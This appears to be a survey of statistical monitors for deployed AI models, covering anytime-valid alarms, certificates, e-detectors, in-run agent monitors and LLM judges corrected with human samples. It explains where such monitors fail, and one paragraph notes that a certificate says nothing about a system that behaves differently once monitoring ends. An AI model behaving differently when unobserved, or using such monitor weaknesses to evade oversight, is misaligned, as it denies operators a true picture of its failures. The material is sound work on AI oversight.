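Betting tests do at least as well as any other kind of test against the claim that each answer fails with probability between 0 and ε. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) study alarms for models that give a range of probabilities for what happens next after every possible history, and this claim is a simple example of such a model. They prove that for every valid alarm there is a betting alarm that goes off no later on any record. They do not assume that the process stays the same over time.

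In the running example used by Kurečka and colleagues, an agent walks along a line, and each move, left or right, should succeed about 75% of the time. Then a wind starts to blow, so moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left only 55%. If the agent moves equally often in both directions, the overall success rate is still 75%, so an alarm based on a single failure rate can miss the change. A monitor that bets separately on moves to the left would detect it. Kurečka and colleagues therefore let the gambler use any feature of the history when choosing bets. The choice of bets affects the speed of detection but not the limit on false alarms.

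### Why certificates lose more than alarms

For a certificate, the gambler bets on success instead, against the claim that the current rate has always been at least ε. This test also keeps its 5% error limit under any drift, but if wealth reaches 20, the operator can conclude only that the rate was below ε at some time. The table lists what an operator may conclude from each result, with a 5% error limit for each.

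| Result | Conclusion if the rate may drift |
|---|---|
| Wealth reaches 20 against "the current rate was never above ε" | The rate has been above ε at some time |
| Lower bound on the running average passes above ε | The average so far is above ε |
| Wealth reaches 20 against "the current rate was never below ε" | The rate has been below ε at some time |
| Upper bound on the running average passes below ε | The average so far is below ε |

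The mathematics is symmetric for alarms and certificates, but a certificate has to establish more. If an operator promises that the failure rate will stay below ε, an alarm only needs to show that the rate exceeded ε once. A certificate that people can rely on tomorrow has to show that the rate stays below ε at every moment, including future ones.

No test can certify a system's future failure rate from its record alone. Compare a system that always fails at a rate of ε/10 with one that fails at that rate for a million answers and then jumps to 10ε. Up to the millionth answer, each possible record has the same probability under both systems. A rule with a 90% chance of certifying the first system's future by then therefore has the same chance of certifying the second's. For the same reason, a certificate for a monitored period does not limit the later failure rate of a system that behaves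 differently once monitoring ends.

No test can usefully guarantee even that the rate has never exceeded ε in the past. Raising the rate to 2ε for one answer changes the probability of any set of records by at most 2ε. A test with a useful chance of certifying a past without violations would therefore have nearly the same chance of certifying a past with this one violation.

Timans and colleagues therefore use the reversed test only for a source that never changes, where a conclusion of safety holds indefinitely. They add that promises about the future under drift would need limits on how far or how fast conditions can shift. With a constant rate, operators could intersect successive intervals and apply an old certificate to later answers. Under drift, they can no longer intersect intervals because the running average moves, and a certificate describes only the answers up to the day it was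 issued.

### What a limit on the speed of change would allow

Suppose the failure rate can change by at most v from one answer to the next. A calculation of our own shows how much this assumption buys. The operator picks a window of n answers in advance and sees no failures in it. If the rate at the end of the window is r, the rate j answers earlier was at least r − vj, so the rates in the window add up to at least nr − vn²/2. The chance of no failures is then at most

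$$e^{-(nr-vn^2/2)},$$

which is 5% when the exponent is about −3. With 95% confidence, the current rate at the end of a clean window is therefore at most

$$r\le\frac3n+\frac{vn}{2}.$$

The first term is the rule of three, and it shrinks as the window grows. The second allows for drift during the window, and it grows. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at n = √(6/v), and the bound is then

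$$r\le\sqrt{6v}.$$

More clean answers do not improve on this. If the rate had been zero for years and started to climb only in the last √(6/v) answers, the record would still have a 5% chance of being clean.

An operator can show that the current rate is below 1 in 10,000 only if v, the most the rate can rise per answer, is at most about 1.7 in a billion. At that value of v, the operator needs 60,000 consecutive answers without a failure, twice as many as for a constant rate. The rate could climb from zero to the threshold over those answers, which take under an hour and a half at a million answers a day. With a smaller v, the operator can rely on the result for longer. If v is 1 in 10 billion, about 245,000 answers without a failure limit the current rate to about 2.4 in 100,000. The limit then rises by v with each further answer and passes 1 in 10,000 after another 755,000 answers, or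 about 18 hours.

The operator has to choose the window in advance, because waiting for any run of 60,000 answers without a failure has the same flaw as resetting the counter after each failure.

The value of v cannot come from the failure record, because today's record cannot show a sudden jump that happens tomorrow. Sometimes the operator controls how fast conditions change and can calculate v from that. If a new group of users replaces the old one evenly over N answers, and each group has its own constant failure rate, the overall rate changes by at most 1/N per answer. But if nothing is known about how often the system fails the new group, N has to be at least 600 million to keep v low enough for a threshold of 1 in 10,000. At a million answers a day, that takes about 20 months. Most operators who rely on bounded drift therefore also rely on a judgement that the new conditions resemble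 the old.

### How a good record delays an alarm

An alarm that is valid under any drift may still be slow. Suppose an assistant gives a million answers at a failure rate of ε/10, and the rate then jumps to 10ε. After m more answers, the running average is

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000\times0.1\varepsilon+m\times10\varepsilon}{1{,}000{,}000+m},$$

which reaches ε only at m = 100,000. Until then, the claim about the running average is still true, so no valid test should reject it. With ε at 1 in 10,000, users see about 100 failures in the meantime, compared with 10 in the whole of the first million answers.

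A gambler who bets against the current rate does not have to wait for the average to rise, but may have lost a great deal before the change. With constant bets sized for a true rate of 10ε, each failure multiplies wealth by 10 and each success shrinks it by about 0.09%. After the first million answers, wealth has typically fallen to about 10⁻³⁸¹, and winning it back takes about 630,000 answers at the higher rate. Timans and colleagues describe this effect with a rough bound on the detection delay. The bound grows in proportion to the time before the change.

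Their own betting rule avoids the losses by betting nothing while the observed rate is at or below ε. But if the gambler computes that rate from the whole record, the rate also takes about 100,000 answers to rise above ε, and betting doesn't resume until it does.

The next table compares the delays when ε is 1 in 10,000 and the system gives a million answers a day. The second row uses the stitched empirical-Bernstein bound from the section on betting.

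| Basis of the alarm | Answers after the change, roughly | Time |
|---|---|---|
| True running average passes ε | 100,000 | 2.4 hours |
| Lower bound on the running average passes ε | 180,000 | 4.4 hours |
| Constant bets for a rate of 10ε, placed since release | 630,000 | 15 hours |
| The same bets, starting at the change | 2,000 | 3 minutes |

In the last case, the gambler starts with a fresh unit of money, and two failures within 1,788 answers are enough to raise an alarm. This happens slightly more than half the time. But nobody knows in advance when the change will come.

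### Starting a new test at every answer

In 1971 Gary Lorden solved this problem by starting a new test at every observation and raising an alarm as soon as any of them rejects. One of the tests therefore starts at the change. The average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. Lorden showed that it is at least 1/α if each test on its own has at most probability α of ever giving a false alarm.

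Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, extend this to confidence sequences. They start a new one at every observation and raise an alarm when no value lies in all of them. If a threshold ε is known, the alarm is raised when no acceptable rate, from 0 to ε, lies in all of them. Without using a threshold, the method looks for two stretches of the record that are inconsistent with each other, so it can also detect a rise that stays below ε. This version requires a constant rate before the change and an early record long enough to estimate that rate well. The average run length is again at least 1/α.

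Running a million tests side by side would be expensive, but there is a shortcut. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, imagine that a new gambler with 1 unit of money joins the game before every answer. If all of them bet in the same way, their total wealth after answer n is

$$M_n=\ell_n\,(M_{n-1}+1),\qquad M_0=0,$$

where ℓₙ is the factor by which answer n changes everyone's wealth. The operator has to store only one number. The alarm goes off when the total reaches 1/α.

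By answer n, the gamblers have brought in n units. While the claim is true, none of them has a positive expected profit, so whenever someone stops the game, the expected total they hold is at most the expected number of answers so far. Shin and colleagues call any nonnegative process with this property an e-detector. When the alarm sounds, the total is at least 1/α, so the expected number of answers before a false alarm is also at least 1/α. This holds even if the failure rate varies while staying below ε and the answers depend on each other.

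A variant keeps only the richest gambler, replacing Mₙ₋₁ + 1 with the larger of Mₙ₋₁ and 1. It generalises CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced for quality control in 1954. The sum is never smaller than the largest fortune, so it detects a change at least as soon when both use the same alarm level. CUSUM can use a lower level, but calculating that level requires good knowledge of how the system behaves before the change. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the sum when conditions vary.

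### What an average run length means at a million answers a day

In the earlier sections, 1/α = 20 meant a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system. For a restarted test, it means an average of at least 20 answers between false alarms. With bets sized for a rate of 10ε, the total wealth in an e-detector reaches 20 at the 21st answer even if nothing has failed, because 21 gamblers have joined.

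The right choice of 1/α also depends on how quickly observations arrive. Shin and colleagues monitored a basketball team with 1/α set to 1,000, which is more than ten seasons of games. An assistant that gives a million answers a day reaches 1,000 in under a minute and a half. To average at most one false alarm a year, its operator needs to set 1/α to 365 million.

The detection delay grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. If the failure rate rises to 10ε and the bets are sized for that rate, the delay is roughly ln(1/α)/D(10ε‖ε), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At 1/α = 365 million, this is about 14,000 answers, or 20 minutes. Operators do not know the new rate in advance, but the average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so they can average e-detectors whose bets are sized for different rates. Averaging ten adds at most about 1,600 answers to this delay, provided one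 of the ten rates is right.

A long average run length is a weaker promise than it sounds. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, points out that it allows a false alarm to be certain eventually and says little about when. A rule that goes off at the very first answer 99% of the time, and otherwise waits for 36.5 billion answers, has an average run length of 365 million. E-detectors exclude such rules. If b is the alarm level and T is the time of the alarm, then as long as the claim remains true,

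$$P(T\le t)\le\frac tb.$$

With b at 365 million, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.3% on the first day and 8.2% in the first 30 days. After a year, the limit reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything. Ramdas proves a more general version in which the operator uses the data to decide how long to monitor, and t becomes the expected length of monitoring. Every alarm that satisfies this version is equivalent to an e-detector crossing a fixed level.

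The later paper *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that this early protection also matters for the theory. For independent data with one distribution before the change and another after it, a delay of order ln b is achievable under the limit t/b exactly when a sequential test with a small error budget would be certain to distinguish the two kinds of distribution eventually. This equivalence no longer holds if the only requirement is a long average run length. In one of the paper's examples, the delay is at most two observations even though the evidence for a change cannot grow at any positive rate.

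An operator who wants at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm can also restart tests. Shekhar and Ramdas give the test that starts at answer n a share 6α/(π²n²) of the error budget, the same schedule used earlier for repeated looks. Shin and colleagues get the same guarantee by giving later gamblers less money, so that all the gamblers together start with at most 1 unit. Tests that start later get a smaller share, so the delay in detecting a change grows with the logarithm of the time before the change and has no upper limit. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) also notes that controlling the probability of a false alarm often means a longer delay.

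For a busy assistant, the extra delay is small. With these shares, detecting a jump to 10ε takes about 22,000 answers (32 minutes) if the jump comes after a million answers, and about 32,000 (46 minutes) if it comes after a billion. An alarm that may be false once a year takes 20 minutes. A service with only 1,000 answers a day would wait 22 days instead of 14, and its operator might reasonably accept an occasional false alarm to save a week. On such a slow stream, a limit of one false alarm a year can also be met with a much lower alarm level, which shortens the delay further.

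### Sliding windows

Many monitoring tools use only the most recent answers, say the last 2,000. This window keeps earlier good results from delaying an alarm, but its effect on the guarantee depends on where in the calculation it is applied.

The guarantee holds if the gambler uses the window only to choose the next bet, because the bet still depends only on past scores and wealth carries over from the whole record. Timans and colleagues suggest using a window to react faster, but warn that a shorter history also makes false alarms more likely if the answers in it happen to be misleading.

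If the wealth covers only the last 2,000 answers, the lifetime guarantee no longer holds. With the same bets throughout, this is the wealth of a gambler who started 2,000 answers ago, and each new answer replaces that gambler with one who started later. The operator is therefore running restarted tests, for which an alarm level of 20 guarantees an average run length of only 20 answers. A million answers a day contain 500 non-overlapping windows of 2,000. If each had the full 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be 25 false alarms a day, not counting those from overlapping windows. The operator can fix this by raising the alarm level to 365 million, as for an e-detector, but the wealth would then seldom reach that level within 2,000 answers.

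The window's length also determines which changes it can detect. The best length depends on the size of the change, as Shin and colleagues point out, and nobody knows that size in advance. A window of 2,000 answers is about long enough to detect a rise to ten times a threshold of 1 in 10,000 at an alarm level of 20. Detecting a rise to twice the threshold takes about 78,000 answers on average, so the 2,000-answer window would usually miss it, however long the rise lasted. An e-detector has no such cut-off because it keeps running the tests it started long ago.

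## Tests on simulated and recorded data streams

In a simulation, the experimenter sets the failure rate and so knows which alarms are false. Recorded data are more realistic, but their true failure rate is harder to establish. Researchers have used both kinds of data to test the alarms described so far, mostly with thresholds near 10%, far above the 1 in 10,000 in our example.

### Alarms that track a failure rate

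Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a classifier that sorts points into two overlapping classes. It misclassifies about 6% of the first class and 33% of the second. A quarter of the original points belonged to the second class, so the overall error rate was 12.7%. They then changed the mix of classes but kept the classifier the same. They counted the change as harmful if it raised the error rate by more than 5 percentage points, which happened once the second class made up about 44% of the data.

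The simulations covered 20 mixes, with the second class's share ranging from 10% to 90%. Each mix was run 250 times with up to 2,000 live observations. More harmful mixes triggered an alarm after fewer observations, and betting bounds detected the most changes. Some harmful mixes were nearly undetectable, however, because the 1,000 data points scored beforehand left a margin of about 2.5 percentage points around the original error rate. The live rate typically had to pass 20.2%, instead of 17.7%, before an alarm was possible. If the second class's share was between 44% and about 53%, the alarm would usually not go off, however long the stream ran.

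In another simulation, the share rose by 10 points every 200 observations, from 25% to 85%. The alarm now used the empirical-Bernstein bound on the running average, and it consistently detected the rise. It could not do so quickly because the running average, by our calculation, did not pass the tolerance until about observation 945, while the current error rate passed it at observation 401.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested images with artificial damage. They trained a small network on clean handwritten digits, then tested it on digits with motion blur, a zigzag line or a geometric distortion called "translate". In 50 runs of each kind, only "translate" consistently raised the error rate by more than the 10% tolerance, although people would probably find it the least troublesome of the three. Five separately trained networks gave the same result. For small colour photographs, they used a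 classifier that gives a set of possible labels, which should include the right one at least 90% of the time. They added three strengths of fog, and only the heaviest consistently raised alarms. How damaged an image looks is therefore not a reliable sign of whether a model will fail on it, which supports counting failures directly.

Timans and colleagues tested the gambler who bets against the current rate, with both ε and α at 10%. They compared it with a plain running average, which raises an alarm as soon as the observed failure rate passes 10%, with no allowance for chance. Each system had an adjustable setting, such as how strange an image must look before the system flags it. They monitored about 100 values of this setting separately, in 50 runs of each of three streams:

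- The first stream mixed ordinary photographs with pictures of house numbers, whose share rose by 5 points every 200 steps. Flagging a photograph or missing a house number was a failure.
- The second used satellite images of land use from 2002 to 2017. A classifier learned from the first 11 years and then met images from the last five. It failed when its set of answers left out the right category.
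- The third consisted of about 12,000 records from a ship's gas turbine with a slowly wearing compressor. A model that had learned from the healthy phase predicted the wear, and it failed when the true value fell outside its interval.

The table gives average detection delays in steps. The third column gives the share of settings in which the plain average raised a false alarm in more than 10% of runs.

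| Stream and data used | Plain average, delay | Plain average, settings over the limit | Betting, delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, whole record | 408 | 4% | 563 |
| House numbers, last 50 steps | 77 | 71% | 349 |
| Satellite images, whole record | 166 | 2% | 262 |
| Satellite images, last 50 steps | 101 | 6% | 239 |
| Ship turbine, whole record | 1,373 | 0% | 1,416 |
| Ship turbine, last 50 steps | 146 | 9% | 394 |

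Betting raised no false alarms at any setting. The plain average was slower than its mean delay suggests, because false alarms count as negative delays. With the whole record, the guarantee added 155 steps to the delay on the first stream and 43 on the third. When house numbers replaced all the photographs early on, betting was slightly faster than the plain average, at 91 steps against 104. A long record of good performance also slows an alarm. On the turbine data, using only the last 50 steps cut the delay of the betting alarm from 1,416 steps to 394.

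These delays would be much longer for rare failures. If every failure rate in the first experiment were a thousand times lower and conditions changed a thousand times more slowly, the 563 steps would become roughly 560,000 answers, or more than half a day for an assistant that gives a million answers a day.

### Monitors that track something else

Some monitors look for any change in the data, whether or not it causes failures. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested one such monitor, the conformal test martingale from the previous section, on their two simulated classes. In one set of 50 runs, the second class's share drifted from 10% to 45%, which they counted as harmless. In another, it drifted from 50% to 85%, which was harmful throughout. The martingale behaved much the same in both, so an operator could not use it to determine which drift was harmful.

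Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, tried to stop such a monitor from raising alarms over harmless changes. They allow the mix of inputs to change but assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. In their example, a hospital model predicts sepsis. If more young adults arrive, WATCH gives more weight to past patients who resemble them and compares the new errors with this adjusted record. An alarm means that the adjustment no longer explains the data, perhaps because the new patients are older than any in the record, or because a new microbe affects children differently.

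On three datasets, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of inputs without making the model's prediction intervals less reliable. The ordinary conformal martingale raised needless alarms on all three, and WATCH did not. They then changed the relation between inputs and outcomes. With the chance of a false alarm limited to 1%, WATCH took 121 to 183 observations on average to detect this change, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's betting test took 514 to 985. Part of the difference is that WATCH uses the size of every prediction error, whereas the betting test uses only whether the outcome fell outside the prediction interval. An alarm from WATCH does not show that a failure rate has passed a threshold, and WATCH's false-alarm guarantee depends on a correct estimate of the change in the mix of inputs.

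*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents PITMonitor, which tracks a model's calibration. For each prediction, it records where the outcome fell within the range the model predicted, for example at the 90th percentile. The gambler bets that the pattern of these percentiles has changed. A model that is badly calibrated from the start gives no cause for an alarm if it stays equally bad, but an improvement in calibration may set one off.

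Farran simulated 10,000 streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it. PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of them, within its 5% limit, and detected the change in all the rest. The average delay was 77 observations for a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for a change that began in a small part of the data and spread. ADWIN, an older detector, did better on this test, with 0.9% false alarms and delays of 27, 27 and 115. But ADWIN does not bound the chance of a false alarm over an unlimited stream, and 2,500 observations are too few to show what happens over years. Two other common detectors, at their default settings, raised false alarms in 97% or more of the streams.

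PITMonitor also gathers weaker evidence of a change as time passes, because it ranks each new percentile among all the earlier ones. The new pattern gradually becomes part of the record and stops looking unusual. If the accumulated evidence has not reached the alarm threshold by then, PITMonitor may never raise an alarm.

### A monitor that raised an alarm in every run

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a monitor inside a working system. They added a small component, a Kalman filter, to three large forecasting models to correct the forecasts as the actual values came in. A Kalman filter is a standard method that updates an estimate with each new observation and gives new data more weight when conditions are expected to change quickly. They ran the system on five recorded streams, including weather, traffic and electricity data, each 12,922 to 52,117 steps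 long.

The monitor scored each forecast error by its size relative to the size the filter predicted. It then ranked the score among the previous 250 and bet on unusually high ranks. If the scores are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely and the bets are fair. The monitor raised an alarm when its wealth from these bets reached 20 units, then started betting again with 1 unit. Each alarm also made the filter adapt faster, on the assumption that conditions had changed.

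Han and Qu first tested the monitor on artificial scores that were exchangeable. It raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs in every version of this test. On the five recorded streams, they tried three versions of the system with each forecasting model and repeated each combination three times. The monitor raised an alarm in all 135 runs. If its 5% limit had applied, they would have expected alarms in at most about 7 runs. The first alarm typically came after about 460 steps, and each run had between 18 and 1,340 alarms.

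The recorded streams may have contained real changes, so these alarms were not necessarily false. Han and Qu therefore ran the whole system on artificial data with a smooth, fixed pattern and independent noise. This data did not drift, but the monitor raised an alarm in all 60 runs, always within the first 67 steps.

The exchangeability assumption had failed. Each forecast covered the next 96 steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 target values. Bad forecasts therefore tended to come in streaks, and the gambler could profit from these streaks. The filter also learned from each error, which changed both the next forecast and the scale used to score it. Han and Qu did not determine which part of this loop caused the alarms on the artificial data. The alarms were correct in that the scores were not exchangeable, but it was a mistake to treat them as evidence that the outside world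 had changed.

They also point out that their version of the monitor has no proven guarantee, because it compares each score with a sliding window of 250 scores instead of the whole record. The low number of alarms on exchangeable scores suggests that the window was not the main problem.

### What the alarms did to the forecasts

Each alarm multiplied the amount of random change the filter assumed by up to ten for the next 50 steps, partly reset its uncertainty estimates, and changed how quickly it discounted old data. On the weather stream, a period of larger errors began shortly before step 18,536. The monitor raised an alarm every 5 to 10 steps, so the filter never had time to stabilize. With one forecasting model, the squared error at step 18,536 reached about 115,500, compared with 9,800 without the monitor. The average error over the whole stream rose from 0.36 to between 2.6 and 3.1.

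With the other two models, the errors at the same step grew so large that the experiment's safety limit ended all six runs. Han and Qu then tried the three effects one at a time. The partial reset was enough to cause the failure, while the boost to expected change never caused it. When the filter received the actual values 96 steps late, as it would in real forecasting, no run failed, but the errors were still larger with the monitor than without it.

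The monitor did not help with the task it was meant for. On artificial data with known changes, the filter took 128 to 155 steps to adapt with the monitor and 95 to 128 without it. The filter's final error was also about four times as large with the monitor.

Replacing the detector did not solve the problem. Han and Qu replayed the recorded ranks through two e-detectors, the restarted tests from the previous section. At an alarm level of 10,000, these should have produced between 1.3 and 5.2 alarms per run, but one produced a median of 320. An e-detector relies on the same kind of bets as the detector it replaced, so if dependence between the scores makes those bets profitable, its total grows too.

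The most useful part of the system was a simple rule that limited how much any single extreme value could change the filter, though the rule carried no guarantee. When Han and Qu corrupted 5% of the values in the traffic stream with isolated spikes, the error rose by 373% without this rule and by 11% with it. A version with a fixed cut-off and no betting kept the increase to 5% or less on every stream, but with one model it made errors on the clean weather data 9.5 times as large.

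### What carries over to failure rates

As the previous section explained, betting against the current failure rate does not require exchangeable scores. If Han and Qu had defined a failure as a forecast error above some fixed limit and monitored the failure rate, a false alarm would have remained unlikely. So their result does not refute failure-rate monitors, but similar conditions could make a monitor's alarms much less useful.

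Suppose an assistant's failures come in streaks of about ten, with one streak per million answers. The average failure rate is then 1 in 100,000, a tenth of our threshold ε. But once a streak has begun, the next answer fails with a probability of about 90%, so the current rate is far above ε. With bets sized for ten times the threshold, each failure multiplies the gambler's wealth by almost 10, and a gambler who starts at the beginning of a streak needs only two failures to raise the alarm. The alarm is correct, but it doesn't help an operator who cares about the long-run average. That operator should monitor the running average instead, or decide in advance to count a whole streak as one failure.

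Feedback threatens the guarantee less. The proof allows later failure rates to depend on earlier alarms, as they will if every alarm makes the operator retrain the assistant. But it does not cover how retraining affects the assistant. Han and Qu's weather forecasts show that the response to an alarm can do more harm than the change it was meant to correct, so operators need to test the response separately.

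Han and Qu recommend that anyone who deploys such a monitor publish its alarm counts on clean data and run the actual software on data for which the guarantee should hold. This is easy for a failure-rate monitor. The operator can simulate scores that fail with probability exactly ε, run the monitor for as long as the real service is likely to last, and count the runs with an alarm. By the rule of three, 60 runs without an alarm are just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of an alarm in a run is below 5%. One alarm in 60 runs is too many, because a monitor with a true alarm rate of 5% would raise at most one alarm 19% of the time.

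This check can reveal programming errors, such as a bet that uses a score before it should be available, but not whether the assumptions hold in the real service. The table lists each method's assumptions.

| Method | What an alarm means | Main assumptions | What breaks them or misleads the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting against the current rate | The failure rate has been above ε at some time | Correct scores, and bets fixed before each score is known | Wrong scores, bets chosen in hindsight, or streaks mistaken for a high average |
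| Bound on the running average, compared with a sample from before release | The average rate has risen by more than the tolerance | Correct scores, a representative earlier sample, and a bound that allows for drift | An unusual earlier sample, or a betting bound used while the rate drifts |
| Conformal test martingale | The scores are not exchangeable | Exchangeable scores when nothing has changed | Overlapping outcomes, seasonal patterns, or a model that keeps learning |
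| WATCH | The data no longer fit the expected change in inputs | A good estimate of how the mix of inputs has changed | A poor estimate, which can cause an alarm without any harmful change |
| PITMonitor | The pattern of calibration has changed | Independent percentiles from one source when nothing has changed | Dependence between outcomes, or an improvement mistaken for a fault |

All the methods in the table except the conformal martingale and PITMonitor allow for some change in conditions. The first two listed also rely on correct scoring of failures, which is difficult when a model does the scoring.

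### Alarms inside a single run

Another group of monitors watches one task at a time. An AI agent may take dozens of steps to answer a question, and a second model, called a verifier, can score each step by how likely the final answer is to be right. The operator wants to stop runs that are going wrong without stopping too many good ones.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a bet against the run succeeding. After each step, the gambler's wealth is the probability of the verifier's scores so far among failed runs, divided by their probability among successful runs. If these probabilities were known exactly, Ville's inequality would limit the share of successful runs that ever reach a wealth of 1/α. But Sadhuka and colleagues have to estimate them from past runs, so the wealth of a successful run may grow on average. On two of the datasets they tested, a threshold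 based on Ville's inequality stopped more successful runs than it should have.

They therefore set the alarm level using successful past runs that were not used in the estimation. They record the highest wealth each run reached and choose a level that few of the runs exceeded. To stop at most 5% of successful runs, their procedure needs at least 116 successful past runs for this step, and with fewer it never raises an alarm.

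Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics problems and other questions. On one set, HotpotQA, with a permitted rate of 40%, it stopped 31% of the good runs and 78% of the failing ones. Using the verifier's raw scores stopped 60% of the good runs and 84% of the failing ones. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping runs early reduced the text the agent generated by 16% and lowered the share of correct answers from 57% to 49%.

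A simpler rule may work as well. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, raise an alarm when the verifier's score first falls below a fixed level, which they also set from past runs. On mathematics problems, the more cautious of their two versions caught about as many wrong solutions as e-valuator with its calibrated level, and caught them earlier, about halfway through. They also found that e-valuator with the uncalibrated threshold of 1/α stopped more good runs than allowed for one of two language models, at permitted rates of 5% and 10%.

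Verifier quality mattered more than the choice of rule. At a permitted rate of 30%, monitors caught more than 90% of one model's wrong solutions with a specialised verifier, but only about half with the model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no effort to obtain.

Both methods assume that past runs resemble new ones. A new version of the agent or a different kind of task can make the alarm level wrong, and the guarantee no longer holds.

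Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the share of good runs that the monitor stops. In Schirmer and colleagues' experiment, one language model got 10% of the mathematics problems wrong and the other 74%, yet a monitor could meet the same 5% limit for both. Suppose a monitor stops 31% of good runs and 78% of failing ones, as on HotpotQA. If 10% of an agent's runs are heading for failure, about 3.4% of the runs it completes will be failures. If harder tasks raise the share heading for failure to 30%, about 12% of completed runs will be failures, while the monitor still meets its limit on stopping good runs.

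Schirmer and colleagues' method can instead limit the share of failing runs that the monitor misses. This is closer to what an operator needs, but it requires many examples of failing runs. If 10% of runs are heading for failure, the monitor can miss at most 1 in 1,000 of them to keep undetected failures to no more than 1 in 10,000 runs. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 failing runs, and the monitor has to catch all of them. The calculation also assumes that the 10% stays the same. To check that, the operator still has to score runs from the live service and track their failure rate.

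## When only some outputs are checked, or a model does the checking

The methods so far assume that every answer is scored correctly. At a million answers a day, people can check only a small share, and they miss some of the failures in the answers they check. A model can judge every answer, but its mistakes then affect the failure count. Both problems weaken certificates much more than alarms.

### Failures that nobody records

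Suppose the threshold, ε, is 1 in 100,000. People check a random 1% of answers and recognise 80% of the failures among them. If the true failure rate is ε, people record a failure in a checked answer with probability 0.8ε, or 8 in a million. By the rule of three, a certificate without a recorded failure takes

$$\frac{3}{0.8\times10^{-5}}=375{,}000$$

checked answers. Since people check one answer in a hundred, the assistant has to give 37.5 million answers, which takes more than five weeks. If people scored every answer correctly, 300,000 answers, or about seven hours of traffic, would be enough.

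The low checking rate causes most of the delay, but the operator knows that rate exactly. The operator has to measure the recognition rate, for example by slipping known failures into the reviewers' work. If the reviewers recognise 80 out of 100, the operator can be 97.5% confident that they recognise at least 71% of such failures. If the operator allocates half of the error budget to this bound and half to the failure count, the certificate requires about 521,000 checked answers instead of 375,000.

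The known failures must also resemble the real ones. If reviewers recognise only 20% of a subtle kind of failure, a certificate for that kind requires checking 1.5 million answers.

Overlooked failures can only lower the count, so they delay an alarm but never cause a false one. Reviewers who wrongly record good answers as failures raise the count and can cause a false alarm. If they make this mistake once in 10,000 answers, even a perfect assistant appears to fail ten times as often as ε allows. With such a low threshold, someone has to recheck every reported failure.

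### Correcting a judge with a random sample

A judge, a model that scores answers in place of a person, costs far less than a human reviewer. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, give example prices of $0.01 for a judge's score and $0.20 for a human review. They study how to choose the best of several service designs, such as designs for a customer help desk. They prove that judge scores alone, however many, cannot guarantee the right choice if the judge may be biased differently for each design. Having people review only the cases that look doubtful does not solve the problem, because when the judge's score influences which cases are reviewed, the plain average of those cases can stay wrong however many people review.

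The solution is to choose the cases at random with known probabilities and weight the results accordingly. For answer i, let fᵢ be 1 if the judge flags a failure and 0 if it passes the answer, and let zᵢ be the score a person would give. The operator proceeds as follows:

1. The judge scores every answer.
2. The operator sets a probability πᵢ, which must be above zero, that a person checks answer i. It may depend on the judge's score and on earlier results.
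3. A random draw decides whether a person checks the answer. Let cᵢ be 1 if so and 0 if not.
4. The operator calculates a corrected score,

$$x_i=f_i+\frac{c_i}{\pi_i}\,(z_i-f_i).$$

On average, cᵢ/πᵢ equals 1, so the judge's score cancels and the expected value of xᵢ is the true failure rate for that answer, even if the judge is useless. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference.

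Suppose the judge flags 1,000 of a day's million answers. People check all of these and confirm 60 failures. They also check a random 1% of the other 999,000 answers and find one failure. Because only 1 in 100 of those answers was checked, that failure counts as 100, and the estimate is 160 failures per million answers. The failure rate among the checked answers alone is 61 in 10,990, which is about 35 times too high.

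To check the estimate safely and continuously, the operator needs a confidence sequence for the average corrected score. The corrected scores' expected values are the true failure rates, so the empirical-Bernstein bound on the running average rate still works once the operator rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1. The operator could also bound the judge's average score and its average error separately, with half of the error budget for each, and add the two bounds, but a single bound on the corrected scores avoids splitting the budget.

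### How much labelling a judge saves

Many monitoring tools process answers in batches. For each batch, they subtract the judge's average score on the checked answers from its average on the unchecked ones, multiply the difference by a weight, η, and add the result to the average human score. An operator who ignores the judge sets η to 0. According to GLIDE's documentation, η, like a betting fraction, may depend only on earlier data.

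The benefit depends on the correlation, ρ, between the judge's scores and the human ones. With the best choice of η, n human scores and N further answers scored only by the judge are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,N/(N+n)}$$

human scores. A batch with 50 human scores and 450 others is worth about 73 human scores if ρ is 0.59 and about 185 if ρ is 0.9.

The lower correlation comes from a real judge. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) describes the GLIDE library and applies it to 568 conversations with AI agents, which experts had already marked as safe or risky. The experts marked 52.5% as risky, while the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged about 65.5%. Intervals based on the judge alone missed the true rate far too often. With 100 expert scores and the judge's scores for the rest, the corrected intervals were as precise as intervals from 143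 to 157 expert scores alone, and they missed the true rate about as often as they should.

In monitoring, the saving appears as an earlier alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* tests this on a small language model that answers exam-style questions. At each step, one answer had a correct label and 15 had only a judge's label. The questions became harder at step 200, and the true error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with the judge's labels and at about step 530 without them, so the judge shortened the delay after step 280 by about an eighth. Better judges led to earlier alarms, with the average falling from step 509 for the weakest of five judges to step 450 for the strongest. The rate of false alarms stayed below its limit.

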